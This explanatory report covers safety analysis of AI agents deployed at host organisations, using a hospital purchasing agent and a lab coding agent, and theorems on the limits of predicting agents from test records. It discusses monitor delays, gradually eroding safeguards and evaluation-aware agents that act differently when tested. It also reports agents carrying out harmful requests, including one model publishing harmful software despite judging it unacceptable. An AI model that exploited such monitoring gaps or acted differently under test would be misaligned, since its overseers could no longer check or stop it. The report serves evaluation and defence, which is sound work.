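The handbook describes System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts identify everyone and everything that gives commands in a system, then look for commands that could cause harm even if every part works.

### Two controllers for one stock of gloves

Suppose a supplier's agent receives write access to a hospital's ordering system to cut waste. It orders goods for planned operations and cancels orders for anything the wards will not need within three days. It leaves routine restocking to the hospital's own stock software, which has run for years. Every night, that software adds the boxes of gloves on the shelf to the boxes on order, and if the total is below 100, it orders 200 more.

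The analysts first name the losses, which are outcomes that the people involved find unacceptable. Here they are harm to patients from missing supplies and money wasted on surplus stock. The analysts then identify the hazards, which are states of the system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. One hazard is that the gloves on the shelf and on the way are too few to meet the wards' needs. A traffic jam that delays a lorry is not a hazard, because the hospital cannot control it. The analysts turn each hazard into a design rule by stating its opposite. In this case, the rule is that stock and incoming deliveries must always cover the wards' needs.

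The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of what each controller controls and what feedback it receives. A controller can be a person, a program or an organisation.

| Controller | Commands it can give | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing manager | Change the agent's permissions, set the reorder level | Weekly spending report |
| Supplier's agent | Place or cancel any order, suspend automatic reordering of an item | Shelf count, all open orders, schedule of operations |
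| Stock software | Place an order | Shelf count, deliveries received |

Each controller also has a process model, its current picture of what it controls. The stock software's process model has two numbers, the count of boxes on the shelf and the count on order. The software raises the second number when it places an order and lowers it when a delivery arrives.

The diagram shows that the agent and the stock software act on the same orders but send each other no information. Leveson and Thomas warn that controllers in this arrangement may act on wrong assumptions about each other.

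In the third step, the analysts go through every command and ask when it would be unsafe. There are four ways.

| How a command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it when it is needed | The stock software does not order gloves although the shelf will soon be empty |
| The controller gives it when it causes a hazard | The agent cancels an order that the wards need |
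| The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent cancels an order before its replacement is in place |
| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | The agent keeps automatic reordering suspended after the surplus has gone |

The fourth category applies only to commands that last for some time. Leveson and Thomas call the four categories "provably complete", but they are complete only for the commands the analysts have listed.

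The last step is to find loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe command could arise. A controller might break down, follow a bad rule, or have an inaccurate model of the system because feedback is missing, late or misread. Analysts also consider correct commands that have no effect, such as a cancellation that arrives after the lorry has left.

The stock software would fail to order gloves only if its total were too high. That would happen if somebody cancelled one of its orders, because only a delivery lowers its count of boxes on order. The handbook lists this as a common flaw, in which a controller assumes that its earlier command was carried out. The agent can cancel such an order, and has a reason to, because its instructions say that the stock software will take care of restocking.

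Suppose there are 90 boxes of gloves on the shelf and the wards use 20 a day. The stock software orders 200 more overnight. In the morning, the agent finds at least three days' supply on the shelf and cancels the order, but the software still counts 290 boxes. When the wards run out on the fifth day, the software still counts 200, twice the level at which it reorders, so it doesn't place a new order.

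The fault is an interaction effect. The stock software worked for years because nobody cancelled its orders, and the agent's cancellations would be harmless if the software's records included them. A short pilot might catch the fault with gloves, since it would appear at the first automatic order, but with a drug that the hospital reorders twice a year, it could stay hidden for months.

The analysis also suggests a specific test, which is to cancel one automatic order in a copy of the ordering system and see whether the stock software replaces it. If it does not, the hospital could pass cancellations on to the stock software or let the agent cancel only its own orders. The same questions about late feedback could have exposed the double order, by leading someone to check what the agent does when a confirmation is slow and how the ordering system handles a second request.

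### What the two organisations would have to disclose

To find the glove shortage, the analysts need facts from both organisations. The supplier must disclose that its agent can cancel orders it did not place, that it does so under a three-day rule, and that it relies on the hospital to handle routine restocking. The hospital must disclose how its software counts boxes on order, which events change that count, and what else can write to the ordering system.

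Neither side has to reveal its prices, and the supplier can keep its model private. That makes the exercise easier to agree on than a joint evaluation of agents that bargain with each other. But since neither organisation can inspect the other's system, each depends on the other to give complete answers. The hospital may not know the answers about its own software if the people who set it up have left.

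### Three methods applied to an AI laboratory

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA and two related methods to a coding agent that an AI company uses internally. The company is a composite based on laws and on documents published by Anthropic, OpenAI and others. Its agent can change the company's own code and infrastructure, so the company is both supplier and host. The researchers asked how staff could lose the ability to check, reverse or stop those changes in time to prevent serious harm.

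System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) examines a written plan for a system and checks whether each safety task has a controller and feedback. It produced about 50 gaps and questions. The public documents describe monitoring and access controls in some detail, but four tasks had no named owner:

- maintaining the policy on what the agent may access
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use
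- pausing or restricting a model that staff no longer trust
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

Somebody inside each company may well do these jobs. Carlucci and colleagues claim only that outsiders cannot tell. They also found a named officer who can allow internal use before a full audit, but no equivalent officer who can narrow that use. This gap may be smaller than it sounds, because under their own list of controls the same officer can restrict the scope of deployment.

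With STPA, the researchers identified eight hazards and grouped about 250 loss scenarios into 35 general types. In one type, the safety team shuts the agent down too late because approval takes too long or the alert is stuck in a queue. Public documents suggest that a person reviews an alert about 30 minutes after the agent finishes the flagged work. An agent that acts every ten seconds could take another 180 actions in that time. OpenAI and Anthropic have since described monitors that can intervene while an agent is working, so this delay may now matter less.

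The third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), looks for ways in which ordinary variation in several activities could combine to cause harm, although no single activity has failed. It produced four patterns:

- Staff grant more exceptions, remove alerts that never seem to find anything, and review more code in the same time. Each change is reasonable, but together they weaken every safeguard at once.
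- The company switches to a new model overnight, while its monitors are still tuned to the old one.
- The agent's code and tests build up until reviewers are judging its new work against its old work.
- A reviewer reads the agent's explanation first, then tends to confirm it instead of checking the code independently.

Any assessment that ends when the agent is connected would miss the first pattern, because the safeguards might be sound that day and weaken over the following months. The second pattern applies to any host whose supplier can replace the model behind an agent.

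Public information was enough to draw a plausible control structure and suggest hazards, but not to show that any of them occurs. The STECA findings only showed that owners were missing. A full STPA would have required more detail about the real controls. The information was least suited to FRAM, which is meant for observing how people actually work, because it only described how they are supposed to work. To go further, the researchers would need figures such as the time from alert to intervention, the amount of agent-written code per reviewer, and the number and age of exceptions to the agent's restrictions. Some of these figures could help an attacker, so Carlucci and colleagues suggest that companies publish summaries and give the full data to an auditor in confidence.

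### Evidence from other industries

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared STPA with the two older methods. Twenty-one students took part, divided into three groups. Each group used every method once, on a different system each time: train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system.

| Method | Share of all safety requirements found | Average time |
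|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 88 minutes |

STPA took the longest but still produced about a tenth more requirements per minute than FMEA. The experiment is weaker evidence about quality. The shares add up to 100 per cent, so they measure how much each method contributed to a combined list, and a method could score well by producing many minor requirements. The students were also beginners, and there were only nine group sessions.

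A better test is whether an analysis finds the cause of a real accident. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, reports a study by Jamal and colleagues (2022) of a fertiliser plant. Before the plant opened, an experienced team carried out a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which engineers ask how conditions such as flow or pressure could depart from the design. The team recommended 436 actions but missed the need to shut off a gas supply valve during one type of automatic shutdown, which contributed to a hydrogen fire. A second team, which did not know about the fire, then applied STPA using only information from before the plant opened. It anticipated the fire's causes with fewer than half as many people and in less than half the time.

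That result is impressive, but the researchers chose a plant where HAZOP had already missed the fault, so STPA could not have done worse than HAZOP on that incident. A fair comparison would also include accidents that STPA had missed. The evidence is also not independent, because Leveson created STPA and one of the study's authors appears to be John Thomas, who wrote the STPA handbook with her.

Leveson acknowledges that very few scientific studies compare STPA with HAZOP. She argues that many published comparisons are unfair to STPA because they match experienced HAZOP teams against STPA beginners, often on very simple systems. The objection is reasonable, but a hospital analysing its first agent would probably be a beginner too. She also says that STPA costs less than other methods once analysts have training and experience, which would be consistent with the students' slower times.

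There is less evidence on how well STPA works for AI systems. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied the method to a published safety argument for controlling an AI system and found that it could identify causes that a less structured analysis might miss. He recommends it as a complement to testing models. Nobody has yet shown that an STPA of an AI agent predicted failures that later occurred at a host organisation.

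### Where the method falls short

STPA does not estimate how often anything will happen. A hospital can learn from it that the agent and the stock software could leave the wards without gloves, but not whether to expect this once a week or once in ten years. For this reason, Carlucci and colleagues did not rank their hazards, saying that estimates based on public documents would give a false impression of precision.

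Leveson and Thomas regard the omission as a strength. They say that project teams often dismiss realistic hazards as extremely unlikely, and that people are bad at judging the odds of rare events. One manufacturer calculated that its aircraft batteries would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. Still, a host with a limited budget has to decide which hazards to deal with first. It can rank them by how serious the loss would be, and sometimes it can estimate their frequency from other data. The hospital could count how many of last year's automatic orders the agent's three-day rule would have cancelled.

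The results also depend on how the analysts draw the system. If they had left out the stock software, which runs at night without anyone logging in, they would have had no reason to ask what happens when the agent cancels the software's orders. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) notes that control structures vary with the analyst's perspective and that this significantly affects the outcome. Carlucci and colleagues expect that other analysts working from the same documents would have found a different set of hazards.

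*STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) partly addresses this problem with a formal structure for writing scenarios, which helps beginners and lets reviewers look for gaps. For example, it should help reviewers notice that nobody has considered a late confirmation. It is less likely to reveal a program missing from the diagram. The hospital could reduce the risk of overlooking one by listing every account that has written to the ordering system in the past year.

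A harder problem with AI agents is that STPA assumes analysts can describe how a controller makes decisions. They can do this for the stock software, which follows one rule. They can also read the agent's instructions, but nobody can write out the rule by which a language model turns them into actions. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts STPA to systems that learn by trial and error, says that STPA's steps fit engineered components well but need reinterpreting for trained neural networks. FRAM assumes that people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it does not cover an agent that deliberately evades its monitors.

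Analysts can partly avoid the problem by assuming that the agent might give any command its permissions allow, at the worst possible time, because they then do not need to know how it decides. This is manageable for a purchasing agent that can only place orders, cancel them and suspend reordering. But Carlucci and colleagues' coding agent can also run shell commands, which are typed instructions to a computer's operating system. Carlucci and colleagues list running shell commands as a single control action, although one command can delete a file, copy a database or start another program. No team could work through every possibility, so the host would have to restrict which files, networks and accounts those commands can reach.

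## A theorem on predicting an agent in an environment it has not met

A hazard analyst may have to assume that an agent will do anything its permissions allow. A host might hope to learn more by studying the agent's past behaviour. If the host had a complete record of that behaviour in one environment, what could it infer about the agent's choices in another?

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), Bellot, Richens and Everitt of Google DeepMind consider a tester who has unlimited data on the results of every action, which is more than any real tester could have. They show mathematically that even these data often do not determine what the agent will do next in an environment it has not met.

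### Causal models and interventions

The theorem assumes that the agent acts as if it had a causal model of its surroundings. A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for how each one gets its value. For the hospital's purchasing agent, the variables might include which wholesaler it orders from, whether the goods travel in the morning or afternoon, and whether they arrive on time. Other influences may be hidden, such as how far away the warehouse is.

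An intervention replaces the rule for one variable and leaves the other rules alone, as *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains. If a new host accepts only morning deliveries, the delivery time no longer depends on the distance to the warehouse, but the other rules stay the same. This differs from looking up past orders that happened to be delivered in the morning, because most of those may have come from nearby warehouses.

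Bellot and colleagues also assume that the agent picks the action it expects to score best on some measure, such as the share of orders that arrive on time. The observer knows this measure but cannot see the agent's causal model. The agent must also be right about what each action leads to in the test environment, a condition they call grounding. The record has to cover every action, so it would be incomplete if the agent always ordered from the same wholesaler during testing.

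### One record, two opposite choices

In the paper's main example, a medical agent chooses between treatments A and B. Patients belong to five equally common types, which nobody can tell apart. Doctors now want to use the agent for people who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a level that only two of the five types have naturally. The table shows two causal models that the agent might have.

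| Treatment | Success rate in the record | Success rate with the second drug, model 1 | Success rate with the second drug, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| B | 60% | 80% | 40% |

Both models fit the record perfectly. They agree about the two types of patient who already had that blood pressure. The other three types never had it in the record, so the models can differ about them. Treatment A would fail for all three in model 1 and work for all three in model 2.

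An agent with either model would choose B in the test environment and get the same results. Once patients take the second drug, an agent with model 1 would still choose B, but an agent with model 2 would switch to A. Further tests in the original environment could never show which model the agent has.

### How far the models can disagree

The record does put some limits on the disagreement. If x is the condition that the host imposes and y is success, then:

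P(x,y) ≤ P(y | do(x)) ≤ P(x,y) + 1 − P(x)

P(x) is the share of recorded cases in which the condition occurred, and P(x,y) is the share in which both the condition and success occurred. The middle term is the success rate if the host imposes the condition on every case.

Suppose the purchasing agent has placed 100 orders with a wholesaler called North. Sixty travelled in the morning, and 45 of those arrived on time, so P(x) = 0.6 and P(x,y) = 0.45. If all 100 had travelled in the morning, those 60 would have turned out the same, and any number of the other 40, from none to all, might have arrived on time. The success rate would therefore have been between 45 and 85 per cent.

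If North sends goods in the morning only from its nearest warehouse, the 75 per cent success rate of the morning orders will be too high an estimate for a host that requires morning delivery from every warehouse.

Now suppose the agent could order from a second wholesaler, South, which is known to deliver 30 per cent of orders on time under the new rule. The agent will choose North, because even North's worst case is 45 per cent. If South is known to deliver 60 per cent on time, the choice is unpredictable, because the record fits an agent that expects 50 per cent from North as well as one that expects 80 per cent. The first will choose South and the second will choose North.

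This example is simpler than the theorem in one respect, because it treats South's success rate as known. In the theorem, each action has its own range. Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one action, because some other action must look better to the agent whichever causal model it has. When the agent has no further information about the case in front of it, the observer can rule out South if:

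P_North(x,y) > P_South(x,y) + 1 − P_South(x)

The bottom of North's range must be above the top of South's. The medical agent fails this test because its ranges for treatment A (20 to 80 per cent) and treatment B (40 to 100 per cent) overlap. If the observer can rule out every action but one, the agent is strongly predictable.

The condition is necessary as well as sufficient. Whenever it fails, Bellot and colleagues can construct two causal models that fit the record but lead the agent to opposite choices, so no analysis of that record alone could predict which choice it will make.

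The condition is also hard to meet. Suppose that 60 per cent of South's orders also travelled in the morning, and 30 per cent of those arrived on time. South's overall on-time rate could then be anywhere from 18 to 58 per cent. This overlaps with North's range, so the observer can no longer rule South out. The observer could do so only if fewer than one in twelve of South's morning orders arrived on time.

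The inequality implies that the condition's shares of the two wholesalers' records must add up to more than 100 per cent. If half or fewer of each wholesaler's orders travelled in the morning, the observer cannot rule out either, however many orders the record contains. If the condition never occurred in the test, the range is 0 to 100 per cent.

The theorem matters for evaluation awareness, an agent's ability to tell tests from live use. Every run in a supplier's record is a test, so the record contains no live use. If an agent with this ability may expect its actions to have different consequences in live use, the record does not rule out any choice it could make there. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the related argument that the results of a finite set of tests can fit several hypotheses about the alignment of a model that detects testing.

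### When the observer knows less

So far, both the agent and the observer have known exactly what the host will change, but often a supplier knows only that the host's ordering system is different. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent knows which part of its environment will change, but neither it nor the observer knows anything about how, the observer cannot rule out any action, whatever the record contains.

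They also calculated how several kinds of partial knowledge affect the medical example. The table gives the lowest value the agent could assign to treatment B's success rate minus treatment A's, which is the worst case for B. A figure above zero would rule out A.

| What the observer knows or assumes | Worst case for B |
|---|---|
| The second drug fixes blood pressure, and all the theorem's assumptions hold | −0.40 |
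| The same, but the agent's beliefs about the test environment may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 |
| The change is unspecified, but 90% of new patients will have that blood pressure | −0.55 |
| The drug fixes blood pressure, but the agent pursues its own measure of health, which counts at least 90% of recorded successes as successes | −0.64 |
| Nothing about how blood pressure will change | −1 |

An agent may also not know that anything has changed. It would then presumably choose as it did in the test, so its choice is easy to predict even though the consequences are not. The theorem is about what an agent will choose, so nobody could have used it to predict the double order, which also depended on how the host booked requests.

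### Knowledge that narrows the range

Tests in varied environments help, provided they impose part of the change the host will make. Suppose the host requires both morning delivery and a new form of payment, and only 30 per cent of past orders had both. The width of the range is the share of orders that lacked this combination, so here it is 70 percentage points. If the supplier runs a test in which every order travels in the morning and half use the new form of payment, the width falls to 50 points. A test that imposes both conditions reduces it to zero. Bellot and colleagues prove that adding such a test never widens the range.

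Knowledge of causes can replace some of this testing. Suppose the observer knew that nothing hidden affected both when a delivery was made and whether it succeeded, and that the agent knew this too. North's expected success rate under the new rule would then be exactly 75 per cent, and the agent would choose North even if South delivered 60 per cent on time. A supplier could get such knowledge by asking the wholesaler how it decides which goods travel in the morning.

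Another option is to predict a model's behaviour from its internals, which Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) studied on five tasks in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. In one task, a language model must decide whether a price lies between two limits, which requires two comparisons. The researchers located where the model represents the results of those comparisons, changed an irrelevant detail such as the currency sign, and checked whether the model still computed them. If it did not, they predicted a wrong answer.

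In changed settings, their best method improved the average AUC by about 14 per cent over earlier methods. This is encouraging, but they predicted only whether an answer would be correct, not which action an agent would choose. They also relied on mechanisms inside the model that researchers had already identified, and a host that reaches a model through a supplier's programming interface usually cannot look inside it.

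### Do language-model agents fit the assumptions?

There are theoretical reasons to expect capable agents to have causal models. *Math for AI safety* describes a theorem by Richens and Everitt showing that an agent must have learned a causal model if it keeps succeeding when the mechanisms around it change. A thermostat does not meet this condition, because it keeps a room at the right temperature only while the equipment around it works as usual. *General agents contain world models* (2025) extends the idea to agents that can achieve a wide range of goals. Bellot and colleagues also cite some experimental evidence from Li and colleagues (2022), who studied a language model trained on moves in the board game Othello. The model developed an internal representation of the board and used it to predict legal moves.

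Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object that such theorems require too much of an agent. They prove that an imperfect agent of a simple kind will fall far short of the best possible performance on some sufficiently complex goal. An agent may therefore understand some parts of its environment well and others badly. A purchasing agent, for example, might know how to log in and search a catalogue but misunderstand the checkout page.

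Lu and colleagues propose testing an agent's knowledge one step at a time. The tester offers the agent pairs of goals that depend on how often a step succeeds in n attempts, and finds the point at which its choice switches. This gives an estimate of the success rate that the agent expects. If the true rate is p, and the agent's performance on these goals is within a fraction δ of the best possible, the estimate's error is at most:

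1 / [2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)] + δp(1 − p) / (1 − 2δ)

With 19 attempts and δ = 0.05, the error is no more than about 4 percentage points. A supplier could use this to check the few steps a host's task depends on. However, the tester must already know the true success rate to certify a step. The method also assumes that the agent can observe its whole environment, but an agent connected to a host usually cannot see what the host's other software is doing.

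Real agents also depart from the assumptions in other ways. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted government forms because it wrongly expected another confirmation page, so it was not grounded even in the environment where it was tested. Language models can respond differently to two wordings of the same request, which is hard to reconcile with a single stable causal model. An agent may also ignore small differences between actions. If the purchasing agent noticed only differences of more than 20 percentage points, North's guaranteed lead of 15 points over a wholesaler with a 30 per cent success rate would not determine which one it chose.

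Bellot and colleagues use causal models without feedback loops, and warn that their bounds may be unreliable where feedback is important. This is the most serious limitation for this report's question, because many interaction effects involve feedback, including the one behind the 2010 market crash.

Relaxing the assumptions about grounding, rationality or the agent's goal allows more models, which widens the ranges. The theorem is therefore more convincing as a limit on predictions than as a way to make them. If an observer could not predict an ideal agent from its record, a less consistent agent would be no easier to predict from the same evidence.

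Still, the bounds describe the worst case. They allow for every model that fits the record, without weighting them by likelihood. OpenAI's replay forecasts were typically within a factor of 1.5, which suggests that models often behave in live use much as they do in replays. But that finding is specific to particular models and settings, and it does not follow from the record alone.

Two later papers add limits. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) drops the assumption of unlimited data and considers models whose behaviour depends on a hidden condition that is rare in testing but common in live use. If the tester expects to meet the condition only about once in the whole test, no method based on the model's outputs can reliably estimate the risk. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) shows that even unlimited records of an agent at work may not reveal whether its mistakes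 come from a wrong model of the world or from the way it uses that model. The uncertainty can be entirely about actions the agent never tried.

### Asking a model what it would do

Many safety tests describe a situation to a language model and ask what it would do, or which action is right, without recording an agent's actions. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (March 2026) argue that such tests are poor evidence about an agent's propensities, meaning what it tends to do rather than what it is able to do.

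The paper points out that a questionnaire has to support two generalisations. The model's answers must match its behaviour when it runs as an agent, with tools and a scaffold, and that behaviour must hold across the situations the agent will meet. The paper mainly disputes the first. A questionnaire typically gives the model a short description that highlights the moral issue and a few possible answers. An agent might find the same facts scattered among emails and files, and it has to work out its own course of action over many steps. It may also have a memory and instructions that change how it reasons.

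The best evidence they cite compares how the same models behave in conversation and as agents. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that models which usually refused harmful requests in conversation often carried them out as agents. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a misaligned model standard safety training, after which it behaved well in conversation but not in agentic tasks. Anthropic's incidents are consistent with these findings, since Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing harmful software on the real internet would be unacceptable and then published it.

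Some of their other evidence is weaker. For example, they cite a model whose accuracy on questions about dates was 27.3 per cent with tools, compared with 3.9 per cent for a similar model without them. That shows a difference in ability, not in propensity. Nor does a gap between models' answers and their actions settle whether a questionnaire ranks the models correctly. It could do so even if it misjudged how often each one misbehaves, and the ranking would be useful to a host choosing between them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that their evidence is preliminary and the question is still open, but they reasonably expect people who rely on questionnaires to show that the questionnaires work.

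They recommend testing agents in realistic environments and checking each test on models known to misbehave. A hospital could run its test on an agent deliberately trained to hide its ordering mistakes. If the test caught the agent, that would show it can detect the fault, though perhaps not in an agent that behaves better when it suspects a test.

Realistic tests deal with the first generalisation but not the second. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young say that a few tests can show a car is safe because it will behave similarly elsewhere, but that nobody can assume this of an agent. Bellot and colleagues' theorem supports them by showing that even a complete record of an agent's real actions is often not enough to predict its next choice. Bellot and colleagues also prove that behaviour alone can never reveal some traits, such as whether an agent believes it is treating someone fairly, in the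 sense that it would expect the same result if that person belonged to a different group.

The theorem also suggests that copying a typical host is not always the best way to test an agent. If 5 per cent of orders at most hospitals face a long delay, a realistic test will delay 5 per cent of its orders. The results would be very little help in predicting how the agent will behave at a hospital where every order is delayed. A supplier that knows delays matter should run a separate test with every order delayed.
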